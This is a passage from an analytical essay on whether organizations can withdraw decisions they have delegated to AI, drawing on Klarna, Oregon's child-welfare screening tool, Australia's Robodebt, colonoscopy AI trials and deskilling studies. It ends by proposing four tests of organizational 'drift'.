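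Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI affects society only when someone deploys it, which gives organizations, courts and legislators many chances to intervene. Before a new model changes how an organization works, someone has to build a usable product, staff have to learn it, and the organization's structure or the law may have to change. They therefore expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve quickly. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it depends partly on organizations choosing to intervene.

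However, slow institutions do not always protect control, because an organization that is slow to adopt a system may be just as slow to get rid of it. Air traffic control, one of the guide's examples, still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the costs of failing to modernise are plain.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, withdrawals should become rarer and more expensive as AI improves, and organizations that return decisions to people should fall behind rivals. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, organizations should keep withdrawing or restricting even capable systems when customers, courts or regulators object, and should survive doing so. Both views are consistent with organizations dropping AI that works badly, so such withdrawals are weak evidence for either.

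### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had claimed that its AI assistant could do the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). It stopped hiring for more than a year while it concentrated on AI. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", which led to lower quality. He now wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

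Klarna took back only part of the work it had given to AI. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks, and ITPro reports that he did not expect to rehire people in large numbers. The new recruits were a test group of remote workers, and he hoped such workers would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents.

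Those outsourced agents probably made the change easier. heise online's *After AI offensive* notes that Klarna's customers had never had to rely on AI alone. Klarna could therefore expand its existing human service, whereas a company that had closed its call centres would have had to rebuild them.

Other companies may have similar reasons to reconsider. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. The figure does not show how many of the disappointing projects companies abandoned.

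### Oregon's child-welfare tool

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening*, the tool estimated how likely a child was to be named in another report assigned for investigation within two years, and how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home in that time. The workers saw the scores and decided which reports to investigate.

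On 19 May 2022, the department told staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that the department gave "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities as its reasons. A spokesman said the tool could not be used with the state's new screening process, but would not say what disparities had influenced the decision.

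The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press reported that the Allegheny County tool, which had inspired Oregon's, initially flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. Oregon had built a "fairness correction" into its version. After the report, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon questioned the department about racial bias. Officials said they had been considering a new process for a long time, so the press and the senator may have prompted the withdrawal, hastened it or made no difference.

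The department replaced the algorithm with a procedure called Structured Decision Making instead of leaving decisions entirely to hotline workers' judgement. Whoever designs that procedure now has some of the influence that the algorithm's designers had. Oregon had developed the old tool itself, which probably made it easier to drop than a product supplied under contract. The department had also paused a second algorithm, for deciding when foster children could return to their families, because its data were inadequate.

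### Robodebt and the courts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation instead of a predictive model. From 2016, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, often spreading the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and received benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if he had earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while on benefits. The government could then claim that it had overpaid him, and he would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

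Recipients and their advocates objected for years, but the decisive pressure came from the courts. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts on the basis of averaging alone and conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. In May 2020, it promised to refund about A$721 million.

Stopping the calculation was much easier than undoing its results. The government had to trace hundreds of thousands of past debts, and a refund could not make up for everything people had gone through while being pursued. An organization can therefore be free to withdraw a system but unable to reverse much of what it has already done.

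### A trial that ended after three months

Less dramatic withdrawals rarely make the news. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes one at her own institution, Stanford, where the endoscopy unit tried an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 40.1 percent of examinations with the tool and 41.8 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The unit did not continue using the tool, although staff were still discussing it.

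This is the clearest case of an organization taking back decisions because it had compared results internally. Doing so was also probably easiest here, because the same doctors were still doing the same job. Klarna, by contrast, acted on its chief executive's view of quality, and Robodebt's administrators acted only when they were losing in court.

In all these cases, someone had found the system disappointing, unfair or unlawful. None of them tests Kulveit and colleagues' greatest fear, that organizations will be unable to give up AI that performs well on the measures they compete on. The cases are also a biased sample, since an organization that wants to withdraw a system but can't is unlikely to announce it.

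### What makes withdrawal harder

Staff who leave take knowledge that the organization may never have written down. The Amazon retail teams that reportedly shrank after automation would have to hire many people to take back all their old ordering decisions, and the new staff would need time to learn the products.

Contracts can also make it harder to take decisions back. A hospital may struggle to stop using a supplier's software if the supplier holds records that staff would need to work without it, or if other hospital systems depend on it. The fee is no reason to keep using the software if the hospital owes the same amount either way.

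An organization can keep all its staff and still find that they have become worse at the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for detecting growths, which they then used on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. These examinations covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

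The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an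 important gap.

The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, no better than the 28.4 percent they had found without it in the first. If the tool helps, the rate should have risen, unless the patients or working conditions had changed or the doctors had become less careful even with the tool on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened.

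*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the withdrawal of AI more directly. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

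| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently from how they had before using it. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a range from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher odds, so a modest loss of skill is possible. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and what they learned from ordinary practice over the same period could have hidden any loss of skill.

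Together, the two studies make lasting skill loss among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades, and a lapse in attention might correct itself once the AI is gone. Neither study covers the harder case of people who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it.

### Four tests of drift

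Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. That would be useful, but it would not measure whether an organization could take those decisions back. A bank that automates 99 percent of its decisions might be able to restore its loan officers within a month, while one that automates 40 percent might not be able to restore them at all. The answers to four questions would better indicate whether the organization's people are still in charge.

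| Question | People are in charge if | A sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | Managers choose the bank's targets for growth and losses for reasons of their own | Managers adopt targets the system proposes and have no other basis for them |
| Who generates the options? | Staff can develop a plan the system did not suggest | Every plan the board sees comes from the system |
| Who can refuse? | Staff have the time, information and permission to say no | Staff can refuse on paper but have no workable alternative |
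| Who can withdraw the delegation? | The bank can run without the system at a cost it can bear | Nobody else can do the work, or the bank could not survive the cost |

The question about aims distinguishes drift from bad management. Klarna's managers chose to put cost first, and Australian officials chose to recover debts using income averaging. Both choices had poor results, but they count as bad management rather than drift because people made them.

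The ability to withdraw a system matters most, because an organization that has it can recover the other three. But managers also need to know when to use it. If the bank's only reports on its lending software come from that software, managers may never learn whether officers would do better. The bank could find out by having officers decide a random sample of applications each month without the software. This would also keep the officers in practice and give managers a current estimate of what it would cost to return the decisions to them.
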